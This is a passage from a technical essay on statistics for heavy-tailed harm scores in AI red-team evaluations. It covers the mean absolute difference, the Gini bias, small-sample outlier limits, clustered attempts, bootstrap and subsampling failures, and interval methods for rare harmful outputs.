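A confidence interval for g is also harder to calculate in this range, because the standard error for moderate tails assumes a finite variance. Ibragimov, Kattuman and Skrobotov, in *Robust Inference on Income Inequality*, note that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also fails when the variance is infinite. They instead divide the data into a few groups, estimate an inequality measure in each and apply a t-test to the group estimates. This method allows for some non-normal estimates, including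 those with symmetric stable distributions, but the error of g is skewed, so the method is better suited to comparing two models by subtracting their group estimates in pairs. The skew cancels out if the models have the same score distribution and the groups are equal in size.

Another option is to accept a lower estimate in return for fewer extreme errors. *Robust estimation of U-statistics* (2015) covers averages over pairs, a class that includes g, and notes that the ordinary versions can be erratic under heavy tails. It builds on the median-of-means technique, which divides the data into blocks, calculates an estimate for each and takes the median, so one enormous score can distort only one block. A simple version with 20,000 outputs, α = 1.5 and ten blocks would typically give a g of about 2.8, slightly below the 2.9 from the full sample.

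### The bias of the Gini index

The literature on heavy tails often describes "the Gini" as biased downwards. This refers to the Gini index, g/(2μ), and not to g. Fontanari and colleagues simulated 100 million samples of each size from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, for which the true index is 0.833:

| Outputs per sample | Average estimated index | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | 0.122 |
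| 10,000 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 100,000 | 0.775 | 0.058 |
| 1 million | 0.790 | 0.043 |
| 10 million | 0.802 | 0.031 |

With 10,000 times more data, the shortfall was still about a quarter of its original size.

The numerator and denominator of the index are both unbiased, but their ratio isn't. Many samples underestimate g, and a few overestimate it by enough to offset the low estimates. Those few samples can't do the same for the index, because a very large score raises the sample mean along with the sample g, and the index can't exceed 1.

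The sample Gini index can be biased even when the metric does not have a heavy tail. De la Peña, Yao and Zou (2025), in *A Scalable Formula for the Moments of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics*, derive an exact formula for the average sample index of any non-negative metric. The formula is no harder to calculate for a large sample than for a small one, and they use it to give a new proof that the index is unbiased for gamma distributions, which include the exponential. But *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) shows that the index is biased for Poisson and geometric counts, which both have thin tails. An index of how unevenly harmful actions are spread across episodes could therefore be biased even if no episode is extreme.

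Fontanari and colleagues propose correcting the index by adding the distance between the mean and the peak of its limiting distribution. They advise caution because the correction depends on α, which usually has to be estimated too. The correction applies to the index and should not be added to g.

### Estimating g from a fitted distribution

Their preferred alternative is to assume a family of distributions and fit it by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed scores most probable. For a Pareto distribution with a known minimum of 1, the estimate is

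α̂ = n/(ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … + ln xₙ),

which is the Hill estimator applied to the whole sample. The Gini index is then 1/(2α̂ − 1), and g is 2α̂/((α̂ − 1)(2α̂ − 1)). The logarithms have thin tails, so α̂ converges at the usual 1/√n rate even when the scores have infinite variance. In the same simulation at α = 1.1, the average fitted index was 0.833 at every sample size. From the variance formula in the paper, its standard error with 1,000 outputs is about 0.05.

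The fitted g is less precise than the fitted index α̂, because g grows without limit as α̂ approaches 1. With 1,000 outputs and a true α of 1.1, the true g is 18.3, and 95% of fitted g values fall between about 10 and 55. About half of the fitted values are too high and half too low, whereas the pairwise g is usually too low, at about 8. At α = 1.5, the standard error of the fitted g with 1,000 outputs is about 11%.

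This precision depends on the Pareto assumption. Suppose the natural logarithms of the scores instead follow the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.14. All moments are then finite, the mean is 3.3 and g is below 4.7. The Pareto fit would still give an α̂ of about 1.1 and a g of about 18, and more data would make these estimates more precise without correcting them. A survival graph of 1,000 scores should reveal this error, but not a departure from the Pareto distribution that begins above the largest score. Fontanari and colleagues acknowledge the risk of choosing a wrong model but still recommend a parametric method when the data seem to have a heavy tail.

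A less risky compromise is to assume a Pareto shape only above a high threshold u. Let p be the share of scores above u. The formula g = 2∫F(x)S(x)dx then splits at u. The evaluator uses the observed shares for the part below u and adds

2pu[1/(α̂ − 1) − p/(2α̂ − 1)]

for the part above it, with α̂ from the Hill estimator. In the laboratories' example with α = 1.5, the top 5% of scores lie above 7.4. The part of the integral below that threshold contributes 1.5 to g and the part above it contributes another 1.5.

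The sum is sensitive to α̂. With 1,000 outputs, 50 scores lie above the threshold, and values of α̂ from about 1.2 to 2.0 are plausible. The estimate of g would be 5.2 at α̂ = 1.2 and 2.3 at α̂ = 2.0. A report that gives a fitted g therefore needs to give α̂, its interval and the threshold with it.

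## Reporting spread from five to fifty red-team attempts

Fitting a tail takes at least hundreds of scores. A red team that pays experts to attack a model, or lets an agent work for hours on each attempt, may have only five to fifty. The reported spread then depends mainly on whether the sample happens to include a severe case.

### How much of the tail a small sample misses

Each independent attempt has a 99% chance of falling outside the worst 1% of cases, so n attempts all miss them with probability 0.99^n. For 30 attempts, this is 74%. A team would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case.

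The missing cases affect g as well as σ. In the laboratories' example, where severity follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, only 1% of scores exceed 21.5. The formula g = 2∫F(x)S(x)dx gives the contribution of the levels above that score:

2∫ (x^(−1.5) − x^(−3)) dx from 21.5 to ∞ = 4/√21.5 − 1/21.5² = 0.86.

So 0.86 of the true g of 3.0 comes from levels of harm that only one output in a hundred exceeds. Smaller samples miss more. For each sample size, the third column of the table gives the score that half of all samples never exceed.

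| Attempts | Chance of no case from the worst 1% | Median largest score | Part of the true g (3.0) from levels above that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 82% | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 74% | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 61% | 17.4 | 1.0 |

When a sample misses the worst 1%, its scores behave like draws from a Pareto distribution cut off at 21.5. The sample g then averages 1.8, and s averages at most 2.3, even though σ is infinite. About three quarters of red teams with 30 attempts would miss the worst 1%, and g would average about 6.4 among the rest.

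Real models also have harmful outputs that a few dozen attempts would miss. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models from 2024 and 2025. They first took one answer per request by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 more. A classifier judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
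|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a request draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 30 tries have a 0.3% chance of producing one. The ranking of models also depended on the number of repeats. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 repeats per request, but to more requests beyond that.

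Some of the increase could come from classifier errors, since one false alarm in 10,000 answers is enough to count a request as harmful. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would by itself produce a figure of about 63%. But the result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a much lower rate. If the classifier makes false alarms equally often on every model, the rate can't be above about 0.002%, and most of the increase for the two larger Llama and Qwen models is real.

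Repeats also inflate attack success rates, because many benchmarks count a request as a success if any of K attempts works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts. Comparing success rates computed with different K is one form of what *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an apples-to-oranges comparison. Severity scores have the same problem if a team records only the worst outcome of each series of attempts. In the Pareto example, the median worst score against the same model is 3.9 for a series of five and 17.4 for a series of fifty.

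### One severe case among zeros

Suppose one attempt causes a loss of M and the other n − 1 cause none. The mean is M/n, the standard deviation s is M/√n, and the mean absolute difference g is 2M/n. The table shows these values for M = 100.

| Attempts | Mean | s | g | Distance of the loss from the mean, divided by s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 44.7 | 40 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 10 | 31.6 | 20 | 2.85 |
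| 20 | 5 | 22.4 | 10 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 2 | 14.1 | 4 | 6.93 |

In such a sample g is always twice the mean, so it adds no information beyond the mean. The standard error, s/√n, equals the mean, so a report on 20 attempts would show 5 ± 5. Every figure in the table can be calculated from M and n, and those two values are more useful to the reader than the figures themselves.

Both measures fall as harmless attempts are added. Thirty more attempts without a loss would lower s from 22.4 to 14.1 and g from 10 to 4, so the improvement would look proportionally larger in g. A second loss of 100 among the original 20 attempts would raise s to 30.8 and g to 18.9. While severe cases are rare, g grows roughly in proportion to their number, as the mean does, and s grows roughly with the square root of that number.

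The true values remain very uncertain because one loss in 20 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%. If every loss were exactly 100, the true g could be from 0.25 to 37 and the true σ from 3.6 to 43. The uncertainty is even larger if losses vary in size.

### Why "so many standard deviations out" fails

Evaluators often describe an extreme score by its distance from the mean in standard deviations. For one loss among zeros, this standardised score is

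(M − M/n)/(M/√n) = (n − 1)/√n,

which doesn't contain M. In ten attempts, a loss of 100 dollars and a loss of a million dollars are both 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean.

Shiffler showed in 1988 that no score in a sample of n scores with standard deviation s can be further than s(n − 1)/√n from the mean. Let d be one score's deviation from the mean. The deviations of the other n − 1 scores must add up to −d, so their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1). The sum of all the squares, (n − 1)s², is then at least d² + d²/(n − 1) = d²n/(n − 1), which gives |d| ≤ s(n − 1)/√n. A score therefore cannot be more than three standard deviations from the mean with fewer than 11 attempts, or more than four with fewer than 18.

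The largest of the red team's 20 losses, 160 dollars, is 4.21 standard deviations above the mean, close to the limit of 4.25. A loss of 1,600 dollars in its place would have been only 4.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the other 19 losses, the 160-dollar loss is about 33 standard deviations above the mean, but this calculation would be impossible if those 19 losses were all zero.

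A second severe case makes each of them look less extreme. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, proved that if k scores are equally extreme, none can be further from the mean than

√((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk))

sample standard deviations. With 20 attempts, the limit is 4.25 for one severe case, 2.92 for two and 2.32 for three. A rule that flags scores more than three standard deviations out would detect one catastrophe and miss two equal ones.

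They found the problem in data on more than 45,000 groups of 14 computer disks, while looking for disks that were busier than the rest of their group. The standardised scores stopped abruptly at 3.474. The team that supplied the data attributed this to physical constraints, but 3.474 is 13/√14, the highest standardised score possible in a group of 14. Each group could survive only two failed disks, so the most serious possible error was to miss several bad disks at once.

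The paper's example needs recalculating before anyone uses it to choose a sample size. It gives 55 as the smallest sample in which five outliers could each be four standard deviations from the mean, but the formula gives 86. With 55 scores, the limit for five outliers is 3.13 standard deviations.

Switching to g doesn't solve the problem. A score can lie at most (n − 1)/2 times g from the mean, and a single loss among zeros always lies exactly that far away. With ten attempts, that distance is 4.5 times g, whatever the size of the loss.

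The same limit affects language model training. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Groups often have 8 or 16 responses, which is about the number of attempts in a small red-team exercise.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that as one reward in a group of n grows, its standardised score approaches √(n − 1) and the differences between the other responses' scores shrink to zero. Their limit differs slightly from Shiffler's because they divide the sum of squares by n instead of n − 1. They also shifted one reward by 16 standard deviations in each of 5,000 saved groups of 16. The group's standard deviation rose by a factor of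 27, and the differences between the other responses' scores shrank to 3.6% of their original size.

The shift was larger than it sounds, because Li and colleagues based it on the standard deviation of all the saved rewards, which is about seven times the typical spread within a group. Even a shift a quarter as large multiplied the group's standard deviation by seven. Replacing the mean with a more robust centre made no difference, because the standard deviation caused the problem. Dividing by g would have partly helped. If rewards within a group are roughly normal, the larger shift would multiply g by about 13, half the factor by which it multiplies s.

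*MC-GRPO* (2026) calculates scores using the median and the median absolute deviation. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases scores on the rewards' ranks, which lowers the highest possible score from 2.65 to 1.53 for 8 rewards and from 15.97 to 2.89 for 256. Both methods preserve the differences between ordinary responses by reducing the influence of the extreme one. This makes sense in training, where an extreme reward may be the reward model's mistake, but a red team should report an extreme loss in its original units.

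### When no attempt causes harm

If every attempt scores zero, s and g are zero whether or not the model is safe, and only the number of attempts provides evidence about its safety.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful outputs, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The same method gives an upper limit of 5.8% for 50 attempts with no harmful outputs, 9.5% for 30, 26% for 10 and 45% for 5.

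Kaur also calculates how many trials a test needs so that a model with a given harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing without producing any harm. The last column adds the chance that such a model passes a test of 30 attempts.

| True harm rate | Trials needed | Chance of 30 clean attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 97% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99.7% |

A clean result can still be informative about common harms. Kaur measures evidence by how far a result should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. Thirty clean attempts reduce the odds of a 10% rate against a 5% rate by 80%, but reduce the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by only 14%.

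A clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. With 520 prompts and a choice between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm, because we would expect about five harms at the higher rate. For rare harms, one harmful output is the stronger evidence. With 30 attempts, Kaur's approximation puts the crossover at a rate of about 2.3%, so for most catastrophic harms one severe case should change an evaluator's mind more than a clean set of attempts would.

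These limits apply only to inputs like the ones tested. Kaur found that the prompts in two standard attack benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Kaur notes that real attacks may resemble the benchmarks more than ordinary queries do, but there appears to be no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. The limits also cover only how often harm occurs, not how bad it is. If severity has no maximum, 30 clean attempts put no upper limit on mean harm, σ or g.

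### Attempts that depend on one another

The calculations so far assume independent attempts. A human attacker usually reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt, so the attempts depend on one another. Kaur counts a campaign of such linked prompts as one trial. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over. Fifty prompts in five campaigns therefore give n = 5.

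One failed campaign can still provide more evidence than many fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, which uses invented probabilities, a campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from a fixed benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses, if the two candidate harm rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign had a 90% chance of success against both models, its failure would provide no evidence. The team can estimate the chance of success against an unsafe model by running the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. The chance of success against an acceptable model is harder to estimate, because that requires a model known to be acceptable.

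Stopping a campaign at the first success also biases the mean loss. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of causing a loss of M, and the team stops as soon as one does. A campaign of n attempts then has a mean loss of M/n per attempt. The true mean is 0.05M, but M/n averages 0.16M, about three times too high, because some campaigns succeed on the first or second attempt, where M/n is M or M/2. Fixing the number of attempts in advance avoids this bias. Otherwise, the team can report how many attempts each campaign took.

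Responses to the same prompt are dependent even when no attacker is adapting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The evaluators drew five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card counts only the prompts. Its figures give a rate of 1.2% per prompt, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience.

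The usual correction for repeated prompts is the design effect. If each prompt has m attempts, and scores on the same prompt have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent attempts. Fifty attempts made up of ten prompts tried five times each are worth about 36 independent attempts if ρ is 0.1, 17 if it is 0.5 and only 10 if it is 1.

The correlation varies greatly between kinds of test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates a typical ρ of 0.74 for maths problems generated from the same template and about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project. The standard deviation of a model's score across sets of 100 maths problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about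 as wide in both cases, but it covered the true score 99% of the time in the first and only 51% in the second. For red-team prompts, ρ could be anywhere between 0.04 and 0.74. DeflectBench's repeated runs mostly agreed with one another, which suggests that ρ can be high for refusals.

Repeated judging has the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each answer ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. If a judge rates 5 transcripts ten times each, the sample still contains 5 attempts.

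### Calculating spread by cluster

A cluster is a set of attempts that share something that might make their scores similar, such as a prompt or a campaign. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them in one cluster, and calculates every statistic within clusters before combining the results. For one of its measurements, treating each response as independent would have overstated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

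Since g is the expected gap between two independent scores, the calculation should use only pairs of attempts from different clusters. If every cluster has the same number of attempts, the steps are:

1. Average the absolute gaps over all pairs from different clusters. This estimates g for the whole population of prompts.
2. Average the squared gaps over the same pairs, halve the result and take the square root. This estimates σ, if σ is finite.
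3. Average the absolute gaps over pairs from the same cluster. This shows how much the outcome varies when the same prompt is repeated.
4. For the standard error of the mean, calculate each cluster's mean, take the standard deviation of those means and divide it by the square root of the number of clusters.

Suppose a team tries four prompts five times each. Three of the prompts never cause a loss, and the fourth causes losses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 dollars.

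| | All 20 attempts treated as independent | By cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25 | 25 |
| g | 44.7 | 50 |
| σ (estimate) | 57.4 | 61.2 |
| Standard error of the mean | 12.8 | 25 |

The average gap between attempts on the same prompt is 25, half the average gap between attempts on different prompts. Mixing the two kinds of pair lowers g slightly, but ignoring the clusters has a much larger effect on the standard error, roughly halving it. The cluster means are 0, 0, 0 and 100, so the data amount to one severe case among four, and the standard error calculated from these means again equals the mean.

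The standard error of g also needs to allow for clusters. *Limit Theory for U-Statistics under Clustered and Weakly Dependent Data* (2026) used simulations to compare standard errors for g with its actual variation between samples. Those that allowed for clusters were between 7% too low and 2% too high. The ordinary formula gave standard errors up to 26% too low, and tests based on it rejected the true value about 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

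Corrections based only on the sample fail when there are very few clusters. When Qiu resampled whole clusters to obtain 95% intervals, the intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten maths templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project, because a single cluster contains no information about differences between clusters. Qiu instead estimates ρ from a pilot or earlier results and uses it to widen the ordinary interval. This restored coverage to 93–98% for the share of problems solved at the first attempt. A red team with two or three campaigns could use an estimate from earlier campaigns in the same way, provided those campaigns used similar attacks and scoring.

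It is better to plan for many clusters because, if ρ is positive, fifty prompts tried once each give a more precise mean than ten prompts tried five times each. But trying each prompt once doesn't measure variation between repeats, so a team that suspects the kind of rare response Angell and colleagues found also has to repeat a few prompts thousands of times.

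## Error bars for the mean of a heavy-tailed metric

The error bar on a mean usually comes from s/√n. For a heavy-tailed metric, neither g/√n nor a version of it rescaled to match σ is a valid standard error, even when the true σ may be infinite and the report gives g as its measure of spread.

### Why g cannot replace s in the formula

The formula σ/√n works because variances add. For two independent scores X and Y with mean μ,

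[(X − μ) + (Y − μ)]² = (X − μ)² + (Y − μ)² + 2(X − μ)(Y − μ),

and the last term averages to zero. Absolute values have no such expansion, so the average absolute error of a sum depends on the shape of the distribution. For normal scores, the means of two samples of n scores differ by g/√n on average. For the laboratories' Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, g is 3.0, which makes g/√n equal to 0.021 with 20,000 outputs. The means of two such samples actually differ by about 0.18 on average, more than eight times as much.

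Multiplying g by 0.886 doesn't fix the error bar, because this recovers σ only for normal data. At α = 3, where σ is finite, it makes the error bar 39% too short. If the variance is infinite, 0.886g still converges to a finite number as data accumulate, so the error bar looks reliable when it is far too short.

### How many heavy-tailed scores match 30 normal ones

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures how the average absolute error of a sum grows. Let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of the sum of n scores from its expected value, which is finite whenever the mean is. The metric κ (kappa) between sample sizes n₀ and n is the number that satisfies

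M(n)/M(n₀) = (n/n₀)^(1/(2 − κ)).

The average error of the sample mean is M(n)/n. It shrinks as 1/√n when κ = 0, the value for normal scores, and wouldn't shrink if κ were 1. If α is between 1 and 2, κ approaches 2 − α as the sample grows.

κ can fall to zero slowly even when the variance is finite. Taleb reports that for a Pareto distribution with α = 3, κ between 1 and 100 scores is 0.28. Averaging 100 scores therefore reduces the error by a factor of about 7, compared with 10 for normally distributed scores.

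Averaging 30 normal scores reduces the average error to 18% of that of a single score. By the definition of κ, an evaluator needs about 470 Pareto scores with α = 1.5 for the same reduction. Matching 100 normal scores takes about 3,000 Pareto scores, so the number of extra scores needed grows with the precision required.

These figures come from applying the definition directly. Taleb also gives a shortcut formula, but it doesn't follow from the definition and overstates the sample sizes needed. For Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the shortcut gives 120 as the number of scores needed to match 30 normal ones, while the paper's exact expression for M(n) gives 44.

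An evaluator who roughly knows the distribution can use κ to plan a sample size. But κ describes the average error over many samples, not the uncertainty in one, so it isn't an error bar.

### What happens to s/√n

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual advice on error bars for language model evaluations. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and printing the standard error, s/√n, in parentheses beneath the mean. A 95% interval then extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean. If questions come in related groups, the standard error has to account for the grouping. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the ordinary one.

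To compare two models on the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference in their scores on each question, which removes the variation the models share. This might help less with a heavy tail, because the differences are as heavy-tailed as the scores unless both models get similar extreme scores on the same questions.

Miller justifies the formula with the central limit theorem and states its conditions, which are finite variance and a large number of questions. With infinite variance, the error of the mean shrinks as n^(1/α − 1). At α = 1.5, quadrupling the data reduces the error by a factor of only 1.6, so a team that plans its sample size by the 1/√n rule will collect too little data.

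The bar s/√n shrinks at the correct rate, since s grows as n^(1/α − 1/2), but it fails because the same few scores determine both the mean and s. The laboratories' distribution has a true mean of 3, and about 37% of samples of 100 outputs from it contain nothing from the worst 1% of cases. In those samples, the mean averages 2.4 and s is about 2.3, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 2.8. This interval is too low and too short to reach the true mean. When a sample does contain an extreme score, its mean may be much too high, but s is also large and the interval usually extends down to 3. When the interval misses the true mean, it is therefore mostly too low, which makes a model look safer than it is.

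In simulations from Romano and Wolf (1999), *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*, the nominal 95% interval for 100 scores from a Pareto distribution contained the true mean 68% of the time at α = 1.5 and only 24% of the time at α = 1.1. For symmetric distributions with equally heavy tails, coverage was between 92% and 98%. Skew causes most of the undercoverage, so s/√n is less reliable for harm scores, which cluster near zero, than for reward scores with similar tails on both sides.

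### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap seems to avoid the normal approximation. An evaluator draws n scores from the sample with replacement, calculates their mean, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval.

The red team's 20 losses show the difficulty. The 160-dollar loss is missing from 36% of resamples, appears once in 38% and appears twice in 19%. The resampled mean depends almost entirely on this count, so the means cluster around 2, 10 and 18 dollars. With finite variance, the clusters merge as the sample grows, because each score's share of the total error becomes negligible. With infinite variance, the largest scores still account for a noticeable share of the error, however large the sample.

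Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the bootstrap distribution has a random limit when the variance is infinite. Even with unlimited data, two evaluators bootstrapping separate samples from the same model would get differently shaped distributions, and neither would generally be correct. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that the variance must be finite for even a very mild form of the bootstrap to work almost surely. Drawing more resamples can't help, since the problem lies in the original sample.

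### Subsampling

Romano and Wolf's alternative uses smaller samples drawn without replacement. It keeps s/√n but replaces the multiplier 1.96 with one estimated from the data:

1. Choose a subset size b well below n.
2. Draw about 1,000 random subsets of b scores. For each one, subtract the full sample's mean from the subset's mean, divide by the subset's standard deviation and multiply by √b.
3. Find the value c that 95% of these results do not exceed in absolute value.
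4. Report the full sample's mean ± c·s/√n.

The method doesn't require an estimate of α, because the ratio of the mean's error to s/√n has a limiting distribution even when the variance is infinite. It assumes independent scores, an α above 1 and a tail regular enough for sums of scores to approach a stable distribution. The interval also depends on the subset size b, so Romano and Wolf calculate it for a range of sizes and choose one where its endpoints change least.

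They also tested a version that uses an estimate of α instead of dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals computed from 100 Pareto scores.

| α | Ordinary interval | Subsampling with estimated α | Subsampling with division by s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 86% | 92% |
| 1.7 | 75% | 86% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 83% | 88% |
| 1.3 | 52% | 72% | 82% |
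| 1.1 | 24% | 27% | 61% |

Dividing by s works better in every row, but coverage is still below 95%. Romano and Wolf conclude that heavy-tailed data require far larger samples for satisfactory results. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013), in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, object that subsampling gives much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap. In a safety report, wide intervals are a smaller problem than intervals that are too short.

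Harm data also often make the division in step 2 fail, because a subset in which every score is zero has a standard deviation of zero. With the 20 losses, about one in ten subsets of size four would contain only zeros. Subsampling is therefore better suited to continuous scores, or to harm scores with few ties and a large enough b.

### Median-of-means

Median-of-means splits the scores into k blocks and estimates the mean by the median of the block averages. It can also be used for g. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a finite-sample guarantee for it. If σ is finite, using 24 blocks puts the estimate within 9.8σ/√n of the true mean with probability at least 95%. Each block needs at least two scores, so this takes at least 48 outputs.

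At 95% confidence, the median-of-means bound is looser than the one Chebyshev's inequality gives for the ordinary sample mean, which is 4.5σ/√n and also requires only a finite variance. The median-of-means bound is tighter only at confidence levels above about 99.4%. Both bounds depend on the true σ, and the sample value s can be far below σ if α is only slightly above 2.

Lugosi and Mendelson give a similar bound for distributions with infinite variance. It requires the average of |X − μ|^(1 + a) to be finite for some a between 0 and 1, and the evaluator has to know its value. (They write a as α, but it is not the tail index.) For the laboratories' distribution and 20,000 outputs, even the best choice of a gives a margin of about 7.5 on either side of a mean of 3, which is too wide to be a useful error bar.

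The estimate itself is usually much closer than that. With 30 blocks, it would typically be about 2.8, slightly too low because most blocks contain no extreme score. The method is therefore reasonable for stopping one output from dominating a comparison between two models, provided the report still shows that output, but it is of little use for computing intervals for mean harm.

### A fitted tail

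The compromise of assuming a Pareto shape only above a high threshold u works for the mean as well as for g. Scores in such a tail have a mean of uα/(α − 1). If a share p of the scores lies above u, the estimated mean is

(the contribution of scores below u) + pu·α̂/(α̂ − 1).

In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, 5% of scores exceed the threshold of 7.4. The scores below the threshold contribute 1.9 to the mean, and the tail contributes 1.1 if α̂ is 1.5. As α̂ increases across its plausible range, from 1.2 to 2.0, the estimated mean falls from 4.1 to 2.6. This range for the mean leaves out smaller sources of uncertainty, such as the error in p.

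Unlike mean ± 1.96s/√n, the interval extends much further above the mean than below it, which is appropriate when the main risk is an unseen extreme. But it assumes that the Pareto shape continues beyond the largest observed score, and the tests of the tail can't confirm that. If α̂ could plausibly be 1 or less, the upper limit is infinite.

### Why every interval needs an assumption

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no method can give reliable error bars for the mean without an assumption about the tail. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, state the result in terms of coverage. If a method always gives an interval of finite length for even one distribution whose moments are all finite, its worst-case coverage over all such distributions is zero.

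An extremely rare output can change the mean without appearing in the sample. Suppose one model has a mean harm of 3, and a second is identical except that one output in 100,000 causes 10 million units of harm. The second model's mean is about 103, but 99% of samples of 1,000 of its outputs contain no such case and look just like samples from the first. A method that covers the true mean 95% of the time for both models must therefore usually give an interval that contains both 3 and 103. Since the rare harm could be of any size, no finite upper limit is high enough.

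The result applies even if every moment is finite, so an evaluator can't avoid it by showing that α is above 2. If the variance is finite, s/√n is correct in the limit, but the sample size needed depends on the distribution and can be arbitrarily large. The evaluator therefore has to restrict the possible distributions, for example by assuming a maximum harm, an upper limit on σ, or a Pareto tail with α in a stated range. The data can't fully verify any of these assumptions, so the report has to state the one it uses alongside the interval.

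If the maximum possible score is known, there are intervals for the mean that are valid at every sample size. Romano and Wolf describe one, due to Anderson, that extends at most 1.36 times the range divided by √n on either side of the sample mean. For 20,000 scores with a minimum of 1, this limit is 0.09 if the maximum is 10, 0.95 if it is 100 and 9.6 if it is 1,000. Romano and Wolf construct another interval that is also valid at every sample size, and its margin approaches 1.96σ/√n in large samples. When scores are evenly distributed over the range, Anderson's interval needs nearly six times as much data to be as short as theirs.

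A laboratory can set a lower limit on mean harm without assuming anything about the tail, as long as harm has a known minimum. Capping the scores cannot raise their mean, so a lower limit for the capped mean also holds for the true mean. Suppose the larger laboratory decides in advance to cap its 20,000 scores at 10. The capped mean would be about 2.4, and using Anderson's margin, the laboratory could state with 95% confidence that mean harm is at least about 2.3. A laboratory can use such a limit to show that a model is too harmful to release, but not that it is safe enough.

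### Small evaluations with bounded scores

Refusal rates and attack success rates always lie between 0% and 100%, so valid confidence intervals exist for them. The standard formula can still fail when the sample is small or the event is rare. For example, if none of 100 outputs is harmful, s is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 evaluations at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. In small samples, bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate much less often than their nominal level.

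The 92.5% coverage is an average over all success rates, but the rates that safety evaluations measure are often near zero, where coverage can be much lower. If the true harm rate is 1%, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, which gives the standard 95% interval zero width. That interval therefore covers the true rate only 63% of the time, compared with 92% for Wilson's interval.

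Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. With k harmful outputs among n, the Bayesian interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. With no harmful outputs in 100, the upper end is 3.7% for Wilson's interval and 3.6% for the Bayesian one. When questions came in groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. Miller's adjusted standard errors were too small in the smaller samples.

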